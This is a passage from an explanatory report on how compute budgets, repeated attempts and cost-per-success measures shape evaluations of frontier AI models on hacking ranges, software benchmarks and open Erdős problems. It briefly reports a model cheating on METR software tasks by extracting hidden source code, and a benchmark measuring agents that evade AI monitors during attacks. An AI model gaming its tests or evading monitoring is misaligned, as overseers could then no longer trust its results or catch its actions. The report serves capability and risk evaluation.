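however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. With a 10% chance of being caught each time, an attacker with a 1% success probability will eventually succeed 9.1% of the time, compared with a pass@100 of 63%. At a 0.1% success probability, the figure is 1.0%. Detection makes both attackers much less likely to succeed, but the tenfold difference in p still matters almost in full.

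Pass@k can also understate what a persistent user could achieve, because the formula assumes that nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. The system built by Kulal and colleagues used error messages to work out which line of a failed program was probably wrong, then tried other versions of that line. For 15.5% of the programs, this reduced the number of trials needed, by a median of 42%. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods from their predictions because the success probability changes as the system learns from its failures. A model can also find and correct its mistakes within a single long attempt, if the evaluator allows it enough time and text.

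## How much compute each attempt is allowed

An evaluator with 100 million tokens to use on a task can give the model ten attempts of 10 million tokens each, or one attempt of 100 million. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, and a token budget is the amount of text a model may read and produce in one attempt before the harness stops it. Budgets run into the millions because text usually counts every time the model reads it. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens of its earlier work at each of 500 steps uses 50 million tokens on rereading alone.

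### Many short attempts or one long one

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls the first approach parallel compute and the second serial compute.

Parallel attempts help when an agent's early choices largely settle the outcome. Suppose an agent picks the right approach 20% of the time and, when it does, finishes within 5 million tokens. With ten attempts of 5 million tokens each, it has an 89% chance of at least one success, but with one attempt of 50 million tokens, it has only a 20% chance if it never abandons its first approach. If it notices every 5 million tokens that it is stuck and tries a new approach, its chance in the single attempt is also 89%, or higher if it learns from the approaches that failed.

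More attempts can't make up for a budget that is too small for the task. If a task takes at least 30 million tokens, every attempt limited to 10 million will fail. The measured pass@k will be zero for every k, although a single attempt with a budget of 100 million tokens might succeed.

### Unfinished attempts count as failures

When an attempt uses up its budget, the harness stops it and the evaluator records a failure. An agent one step from finishing gets the same result as one that was lost from the start. The measured success rate at a budget of B tokens is really

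success rate at B = chance that an attempt succeeds within B tokens

If this rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the published score is a minimum.

For years the compute limit mattered little, because agents lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, and extra tokens rarely helped. AISI and the security company Irregular found that this had begun to change with models released around November 2025. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), they ran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both older and newer models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones kept improving for longer. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10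 million would have recorded no successes on those tasks.

In AISI's evaluations, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. The institute gives an illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to affect a decision about a dangerous-capability threshold. If each doubling helped equally, the model would gain about 5.4 points each time and reach 17.5% at 10 million tokens. The first 12.5 points would then take 8 million more tokens per attempt, and the next 12.5 would take another 40 million. Beyond some budget, extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway, and the number of tokens used per success starts to rise.

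AISI cautions that the study made too few attempts to measure success rates precisely and could not fully separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. The harness matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Both organisations used software that condensed the earlier part of a long attempt so that the agent could continue. Without this software, a larger budget might have made little difference.

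### Why the longest tasks suffer most

AISI later compared the number of tokens a task requires with the time a skilled person needs for it. It used the successful attempt with the fewest tokens for each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on tasks that take an hour, and billions on tasks that take a week. Across both sets, a task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

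A fixed compute budget cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first, while short tasks still get a full attempt. Success is often already rare on these long tasks, so the cut-off removes successes on the tasks where an average is least informative.

But human time is only a rough guide to how much compute a task needs. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six hacking tasks that take humans eight hours or more on every attempt, with only 2.5 million tokens each.

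Evaluators can find out how much a token budget limits a model by recording why each failed attempt ended. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's broader study of the subject. When the harness told models whether each answer was correct, 39% of failed attempts on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the harder set of software problems, about 1% did. The harness stopped almost all the other failed attempts on SWE-Bench Pro because the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. More tokens would help in those cases only if the model could be made to try something else.

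### Software, mathematics and health

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger compute budgets than evaluators normally use. The models could submit many answers in each attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any answer was correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget, and the gain from dividing the larger budget among ten separate attempts instead of using it all on one.

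| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Further gain from splitting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
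| HealthBench (health advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

The gains on the software tests are small because evaluators already use large budgets for them, so most of the improvement comes at budgets below those in the table. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two tests by about 25%, so the small gains don't show that agents can write software with little compute. But the joint study with Irregular mentions results from METR suggesting that performance on some software tasks stops improving at high budgets, and doubling an already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro barely improved performance.

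In mathematics, the gain was large on average but varied greatly between models, and the researchers used only 12 problems. The two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

The clearest plateau is on HealthBench, where a second AI model grades answers to medical questions against doctors' criteria. All six models stopped improving within the usual budget. One reason may be that an agent can run a program to see whether it works but cannot test medical advice in a comparable way. The stopping rule may also have contributed, since nearly every attempt ended with the model repeating itself rather than running out of budget.

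Making ten separate attempts instead of one raised the chance of at least one success on HealthBench from 50% to 78%. For this comparison, McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median. A patient who received ten answers would still have to work out which ones were good.

Feedback had a similar effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. Letting models submit further answers raised scores by 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 points when it didn't. Someone writing an exploit gets this feedback automatically, because the exploit either works or fails, but someone asking an obscure history question usually doesn't.

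The newest models gained least from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one attempt of 10 million tokens than with ten attempts of 1 million each. An evaluator who relied on many short attempts would therefore have underestimated these models more than older ones.

McFadyen and colleagues also asked whether newer models were solving new tasks or solving the same ones more often. They found both, and on the hacking, mathematics and command-line tasks, the gains were greatest for the harder tasks. But to exclude lucky results, they counted a task as solvable by a model only if at least two of five attempts succeeded. A task with a 5% success probability would meet that threshold only about 2% of the time. Their measure works well for abilities that a user can depend on, but it leaves out most rare successes.

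Progress was also uneven. According to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Time horizons

A time horizon summarises results on tasks of many lengths as a single duration. In METR's version, as Zhao describes it, researchers fit a curve relating a model's success rate to the time people need for each task, then report the task length at which the curve passes 50%. AISI mostly uses 80%. A model with an 80% horizon of two hours should succeed in four out of five attempts at similar tasks that take an expert two hours. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its hacking tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

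The horizon depends on the token budget as well as the model. Suppose an agent uses a million tokens for every hour a task would take a human and, given enough tokens, succeeds in 90% of attempts at tasks of up to 20 hours. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, it fails at every task longer than two and a half hours. Raising the budget to 50 million gives it enough tokens for all of these tasks, so the same agent's 80% horizon rises from about two and a half hours to 20.

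AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated 80% horizon on hacking tasks from roughly two hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to four hours.

The sevenfold rise is smaller than the budget increase would suggest. Judging by AISI's comparison of tokens and human time, 20 times as many tokens should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long, so agents must also have failed at long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens.

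The 14-hour figure is very uncertain. When AISI described its hacking tasks earlier in 2026, the longest took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon would be longer than any task in the test. AISI also said then that without the 2.5-million-token limit, the best models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. The result is good evidence that the smaller budget understated what these models can do, but weak evidence of how much it understated them.

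The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon at 2.5 million tokens per task had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In a later analysis of models released between about April 2025 and April 2026, it found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. For example, a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every two and a half months and grow about 28-fold in a year. The 60% figure is approximate because AISI compared only a small number of models.

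Scoring rules can matter even more than budgets. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model sometimes cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 11 hours (plausible range: five to 40 hours) if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, which is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

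Evaluators can learn little about rare successes on much longer tasks from an 80% horizon or from Ord's half-lives, so they have to run those tasks as well.

### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

AISI's cyber ranges are long tasks of this kind. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with no passwords and must find weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it controls the network. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

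Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million, so every model would have scored zero at the 2.5 million tokens that AISI uses for its time horizons.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the first results, from April 2026. AISI then tested a later version, or checkpoint, of the same model.

| Model | Average steps in The Last Ones | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
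|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 | no |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | no |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | not stated | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not stated | 3 of 10 | no |

The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed about 38% more steps on average than Opus 4.6, and it was the first model to complete the whole attack. Most of the rise in the average came from its three complete attempts, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took in total. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6's average.

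The average is still useful when no model finishes, because it shows how close each one came. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for example, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement between checkpoints. If both checkpoints of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still have achieved at least six of the nine completions about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which is further evidence that it was better. The first checkpoint had got stuck in the office-network part of that attack, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

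With only two ranges, the results also depend heavily on how AISI built them. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a way to generate ranges automatically, and its benchmark contains 1,148 of them, built from 287 chains of attack. One of the models tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 23.5% of its attacks and got through 32.9% of the chain on average. The completed attacks account for most of that average, and the remaining attempts got only about 12% of the way on average. The model usually either finished or failed early, although the overall average could suggest that it regularly stopped about a third of the way through. Even with the most helpful instructions, which included the flaws to use and the passwords required, the best model failed on nearly half of the ranges.

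### Later models and harder targets

Later models have improved quickly on multi-step attacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success on a benchmark of complete attacks rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On separate challenges involving real software and hardware, the success rate at the "hard" level rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any at the "elite" level above it.

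GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, in all 12 attempts. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no weakness planted for the agent to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. AISI excluded a twelfth, which a technical fault had interrupted. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI thought it might have with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

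These perfect scores depended on long attempts. According to Constantin, the median time to complete the range was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every attempt after 24 hours, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have become failures, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would have remained.

None of the three ranges had human defenders. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also lacked defensive software, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated defences, but a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders, partly because models may soon complete most undefended ranges.

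Defenders would also make a large budget less useful, since a longer attack gives them more time to notice it. If they had a 5% chance of noticing the attack in each hour, a 15.4-hour attack would go unnoticed about 45% of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack about 11% of the time.

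## Expected cost per success

Expected cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, published in December 2025, argues for reporting it alongside the success rate. Whether someone can afford enough attempts to get a rare success depends on both the price of each attempt and its chance of success. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts looks weak, but if each attempt costs $1, an attacker can expect to spend about $100 for a success.

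Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. An attacker makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is back where they started. The expected number of attempts, N, therefore satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. If an attempt costs c on average, then

expected cost per success = c / p

A tenfold rise in p lowers the attacker's expected cost as much as a tenfold fall in c. A new model that is no more capable than the old one but a hundred times cheaper would cut the expected cost of a successful attack from $100,000 to $1,000.

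Irregular gives results for a leading model on two of its hacking challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting badly used cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model succeeded more often on the second challenge, but each success cost four times as much, partly because Irregular allowed 1,000 turns per attempt instead of 100. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the expected cost per success is manageable, even if each attempt has only a slim chance of succeeding. That is reasonable if the attacker can keep trying.

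### What the mean hides

Some attackers will spend less than the expected cost before succeeding, and others will spend more. When successes are rare, the chance of having none after spending m times the expected cost is about e^−m.

| Spending, relative to the expected cost | Amount in the cryptography challenge | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | $22 | 10% |
| 0.7 times | $157 | 50% |
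| Equal | $224 | 63% |
| 2 times | $448 | 86% |
| 3 times | $672 | 95% |

About one in seven attackers would still have no success after spending twice the expected cost. But if 1,000 people each spent only $22, about 100 would succeed. So even if most attackers can't afford the expected cost, some of them may still succeed.

The estimate can also be very uncertain, because it depends on a count of rare events. Opus 4.6 wrote two full exploits in 250 attempts at the Firefox test. If each attempt had cost $10, the estimated cost per success would be $1,250, but the true figure could plausibly be from $350 to $10,000. The top of that range is about thirty times the bottom. With ten successes, it would be about four times the bottom.

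Irregular doesn't give the number of attempts behind its two examples. One success in 24 attempts would produce a rate of 4.16%. If that was the count, the true expected cost could be as low as $190 or as high as $38,000.

A single cost per success for a whole benchmark can hide rare successes, just as an average score can. Suppose a model succeeds in 50% of attempts at half the tasks and 0.1% at the other half, and each attempt costs $1. Its overall cost per success is $3.99. If its success rate on the hard tasks rises to 1%, the expected cost of completing one of them falls from $1,000 to $100, but the overall figure falls only to $3.92. Evaluators need to calculate the cost separately for each task, or at least each level of difficulty.

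### The lowest point on the cost curve

In Irregular's network challenge, successful attempts cost $7.15 on average, while failed attempts cost about $42 because they usually ran to the limit. Failures accounted for over 99% of the $965 expected cost per success. If no successful attempt had cost more than $15, stopping each attempt at $15 would have cut the expected cost per success to about $350.

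Stopping attempts too early raises the expected cost per success because it turns would-be successes into failures. An invented example shows how this cost can fall and then rise as the limit increases. Successes in the example are so rare that nearly every attempt uses the full limit.

| Spending limit per attempt | Success rate | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.1% | $5,000 |
| $10 | 2.0% | $500 |
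| $20 | 3.0% | $667 |
| $50 | 3.2% | $1,563 |

AISI and Irregular found this pattern on subsets of their difficult hacking tasks. They recommend using the lowest point on the curve, so that a badly chosen limit doesn't make an attack look more expensive than it needs to be.

With few successes, however, the lowest point on the curve tends to underestimate the expected cost per success. If only one attempt succeeded, the curve reaches its minimum at the amount that attempt cost, even if that is a poor limit for future attempts. An evaluator can check the estimate by choosing the limit from one set of attempts and measuring the cost per success on another. AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so the main expense is repeating them over many tasks.

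The limit with the lowest cost per success can also miss successes that a higher limit would produce. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on the Cybench hacking puzzles. With a limit of $0.80 per attempt, the open model DeepSeek v4 Flash had a success rate of 76.1% and a cost of $1.03 per puzzle solved. Raising the limit to $2.10 increased the success rate to 86.4% and the cost per puzzle solved to $1.45. The extra puzzles cost about $4.60 each.

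GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost in the study, $0.42 per puzzle solved, but it succeeded in only 11 of its 117 attempts (9.4%). It refused the other 106, which cost almost nothing. The $0.42 figure is therefore a poor guide to what the remaining puzzles would cost someone who got past the refusals. Kassianik and colleagues also appear to divide the cost of three rounds of attempts by the number of puzzles solved per round. That would make their figures three times as high as those from Irregular's formula, but it wouldn't affect comparisons between models.

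### The OpenBSD search

The cost of a success should include the attempts that failed. Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD in a run that cost under $50, but this was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

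The cost per success also depends on what counts as a success. The search produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 findings in all, the average cost was about $500 per finding, but finding the most serious one took the whole $20,000. An evaluator who uses severity tiers should therefore give a separate cost for each tier.

Anthropic told the agent in each of the thousand runs to concentrate on a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws, so the runs were not repeated attempts at one task. Someone who already knew which file to examine, perhaps from a published fix, might pay far less than $20,000.

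When success is common, the price of a successful run is a better guide to the expected cost per success. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for known flaws in Linux for under $2,000, and succeeded in more than half of its attempts on 40 such flaws. If failed attempts cost no more than that run, the expected cost per exploit was under $4,000.

### Spreading a fixed budget over many tasks

An attacker with thousands of possible targets may care only about how many they can break into for a fixed sum. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) call this measure coverage@cost, the expected number of different tasks solved with a given total budget. They prove that "reset and discard" is the best way to allocate independent attempts when nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard. The method attempts every task once, discards the solved ones, and repeats with the rest.

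A model is always more likely to succeed at a random untried task than at one it has already failed, because each failure is evidence that the task is hard. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on half the tasks and a 1% chance on the other half. Its first attempt at a random task succeeds 25.5% of the time. If that attempt fails, a second attempt at the same task has a 17.4% chance of success, and after five failures the chance is only 2.6%.

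The alternative in the study is to keep trying each task until it is solved. The expected number of attempts per task is then the average of 1/p, which in the example is (2 + 100) / 2, or 51. In the first round of reset and discard, the expected number of attempts per success is 1 divided by the average of p, which is 1 / 0.255, or about 3.9. With 1,000 attempts and at least 1,000 tasks, trying each task until it is solved yields about 20 solved tasks, and reset and discard yields about 255.

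The difference can be even larger on benchmarks where the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts at each one follows a power law, falling in proportion to k^−α. If α is below 1, the average of 1/p is infinite, and the number of tasks solved by sticking with each one grows only as the budget to the power α. Meir and colleagues measured an α of 0.34 for a small Llama model on the HumanEval programming problems. At that rate, ten times the budget would solve only about 2.2 times as many problems, compared with ten times as many under reset and discard, as long as untried problems remained.

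The small Llama model solved 81% of school mathematics problems in the first round, compared with 34% when it used the same number of attempts to solve them one by one. On a set of real software bugs, a coding agent reached the same coverage at 18 to 38 times lower cost. These savings are relative to an extreme strategy of never giving up on a bug, whereas most people would eventually abandon a hopeless one.

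Reset and discard gets the easy successes first, but it does not reduce the average number of attempts needed for any particular hard task. A task with a 1% success probability still takes 100 attempts on average. The method therefore helps a criminal who will accept any victim, but not one who wants to break into a particular bank.

### When failed attempts are cheap

Irregular recommends using expected cost per success when attackers can choose among many targets, retry without serious consequences and need to succeed only occasionally. A failed attack over the internet often leaves the target unchanged. Defenders have to pick out real threats from large numbers of failed attacks and ordinary traffic.

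The measure works poorly for a skilled group attacking one well-defended system, because a failure may alert the defenders, close the route the group was using or cause a diplomatic incident. Once the route is closed, spending more does not allow another attempt. The chance of success in the first few attempts then matters more than the cost of running the model.

When failure is costly but not final, the evaluator can add its cost. If each failed attempt costs the attacker an extra amount L,

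expected cost per success = (c + (1 − p)L) / p

Suppose each failure in Irregular's cryptography challenge exposed a server that cost the attacker $100 to replace. The expected cost per success would rise from $224 to about $6,000, nearly all of it for servers.

Attackers can test an exploit on their own machines as often as they like, but Anthropic points out that they may have only one chance to use it on the target. For one Chrome flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that was nearly fully reliable. The expected cost of writing an exploit would not reflect this gain in reliability.

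Making many attempts can also expose an attacker. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes GPT-5.2, uses single-attempt success on a test of web-application attacks, partly because a model that succeeds consistently may avoid defences that look for large-scale attacks.

*StealthBench* (2026) estimates the cost of staying hidden by counting only successes that pass a review by three AI judges. This multiplied the cost per success by 1.7 for GLM 5.2, to $0.54, and by 1.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, to $2.05. The cost less than doubled because more than half of the successes passed. But the judges only reviewed the agents' actions, whereas real defenders could have stopped an attack or blocked the next one.

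The attacker also needs a cheap way to recognise a success. Carlini and colleagues found this easy for memory errors, because a standard tool detects them when the program runs. All 112 such flaws that Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real. Flaws in a program's logic, such as a way to log in without a password, are harder to confirm automatically. If a model claimed success in 10% of its attempts at Irregular's cryptography challenge, and an expert charged $200 to check each claim, the expected cost per success would rise from $224 to about $1,400.

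### Changing prices and different attackers

Dollar costs can go out of date quickly. Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. If a new model used as many tokens and succeeded as often as the old one, halving the token price would halve the expected cost of a successful attack. Irregular suggests repeating tests periodically or publishing token counts, which readers can convert to dollars at current prices.

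The cost also depends on who is paying. A skilled group may have better software than the evaluator and need fewer attempts, while a novice may be unable to reproduce the evaluator's harness. Published costs often leave out other expenses. Kassianik and colleagues, for instance, count the price of the model and of paid lookups but exclude computing infrastructure and human analysts' time. A test without active defences will probably understate what an attack on a real company would cost.

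Comparing a model with a human expert requires further assumptions. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley estimated the cost of completing The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company attack. Bowley assumed that one Mythos Preview attempt cost about $880. Since three of ten attempts succeeded, each success cost roughly $2,900 to $3,500. A human expert would cost $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour, so Bowley concluded that the human was cheaper.

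Small changes to these figures reverse the conclusion. At AISI's estimate of 20 hours, the human would cost $2,500 to $3,800. The estimate of $880 per attempt is also probably too high. Bowley started from an Opus 4.6 attempt that used 100 million tokens and cost about $80. He multiplied that cost by five because Mythos Preview has a higher price, then roughly doubled it because the later steps need more tokens. But AISI limited every attempt to 100 million tokens. Without the doubling, an attempt would cost about $400 and a success about $1,300.

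The comparison was also soon out of date. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, so even at $880 an attempt it would cost less than $1,500 per success. Bowley's estimate assumes that the human always succeeds and that an attacker can hire a suitable expert at ordinary British rates.

### Costs in system cards

Some developers now publish costs in their system cards, but the figures are usually of little use for estimating costs on the hardest tasks. Irregular notes that the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the average cost per attempt on CyberGym, both for all attempts and for successful ones. Readers can combine these figures with the success rate to calculate an overall cost per success.

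OpenAI published average costs per success for GPT-5.2 from Irregular's tests: $10.80 for finding and exploiting flaws, $3.70 for simulated network attacks and $12.90 for avoiding detection. These averages cover only the challenges that the model solved, so a more capable model could look more expensive. Suppose a model solves nine challenges at $5 each, and its successor also solves a tenth at $500. The average would rise from $5 to $54.50, although the first nine would still cost $5 each.

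Later reports compare models without giving dollar amounts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* states that GPT-5.5 solved more multi-step challenges than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Irregular's estimate that a success with GPT-6 Astra cost roughly one-third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. This assumption separates a change in ability from a change in price.

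More frequent success could explain much of that fall. On Irregular's tests with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both had used the same number of tokens, the cost per solved challenge would have fallen to about 40% of its earlier level. Irregular adds that the successful runs were substantially cheaper.

The estimate doesn't cover fully hardened targets, because the cost per success can't be calculated from either total spending or the success rate when there are no successes. For these targets, Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before stopping, since failure after $10,000 of attempts is much stronger evidence of difficulty than failure after $2.

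## Rare successes on unsolved mathematics problems

One correct proof settles an open mathematics problem, however many attempts failed before it. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step. Nobody has to read the failed attempts, and their only downside is the compute they use.

There are also plenty of unsolved problems to try. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site listed 1,217 problems in September 2026, of which 652 were unsolved.

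Checking is much harder when the proof is in ordinary language. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom says that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. Writing the proof in Lean avoids this problem but can add a lot of work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about arrangements of points in a plane, in 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A person also still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem, because a computer can't.

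### A success rate of one or two per cent

Early in 2026, a public database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of only 1–2%, mostly on easier problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported these rates and a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that people rarely publish failures, while successes go viral.

At that rate, one attempt at each of 652 open problems would produce about 7 to 13 solutions. Someone who heard about the solutions but not the 640 or so failures could easily conclude that the model can solve most Erdős problems.

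The successes clustered around easier problems, which suggests that a second round of attempts would mostly have solved the same ones, though the success rate alone doesn't show this.

Google DeepMind published two large searches and said how many problems each one covered. In January, its researchers reported using Gemini on 700 conjectures. They solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another of its teams reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

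Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine resolved formal statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the search cost about $12,000 per resolved statement, or about $26,000 per unambiguously resolved problem.

A problem listed as open may also have a forgotten solution. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-written proof for problem 333. He and his friend Liam Price believed it was the first problem that an AI had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper.

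OpenAI announced ten new results in August 2026 and said each cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If the rumour was right and every attempt cost $2,000, OpenAI spent about $100,000 per solution.

### A controlled test on 68 conjectures

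Epoch AI worked with Bloom on a benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, that would replace such guesses with a known number of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom give five reasons why announced solutions are poor evidence of what AI can do, four of them from a lecture by Tao. Developers often don't disclose their failures, their costs or how much help mathematicians gave. The model's training data may have contained much of the solution. Different models also try different problems, so nobody can tell whether one model is better or its problems were easier.

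Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and seemed especially difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The selection reflects his own tastes. Seven of the conjectures concern one type of number set, so a single insight could settle several of them.

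The model receives each conjecture in Lean and must prove or disprove it. It works without human help or internet access, but it can run programs, delegate work to other agents and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each attempt ends when the model submits a valid proof, spends $300 or works for 72 hours. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the right statement without extra assumptions. A model that finds a correct argument but can't write it in Lean within the limits fails.

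Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture:

| Model | Conjectures resolved |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 of 68 (3%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 |

GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74, about colouring networks, in 15 hours for $218, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, in 16 hours for $247. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost per resolved conjecture at about $10,000.

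An accident showed that the spending limit affected the result. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. As a result, attempts meant to stop at $300 could run to about $550. One of them disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and was described by Erdős as "perhaps my first serious problem". That attempt cost $405, over the intended limit, so Epoch AI left it out of the score.

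### What repeated attempts added

Epoch AI also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets or a different harness. The table includes the original attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
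| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | unresolved | 0 of 172 | none |

GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures every time, three sometimes, and the others never, so the score of 3% is not a typical success probability for these conjectures. Repeated attempts were useful for problems 548 and 571, because a single attempt would probably have failed to resolve each of them.

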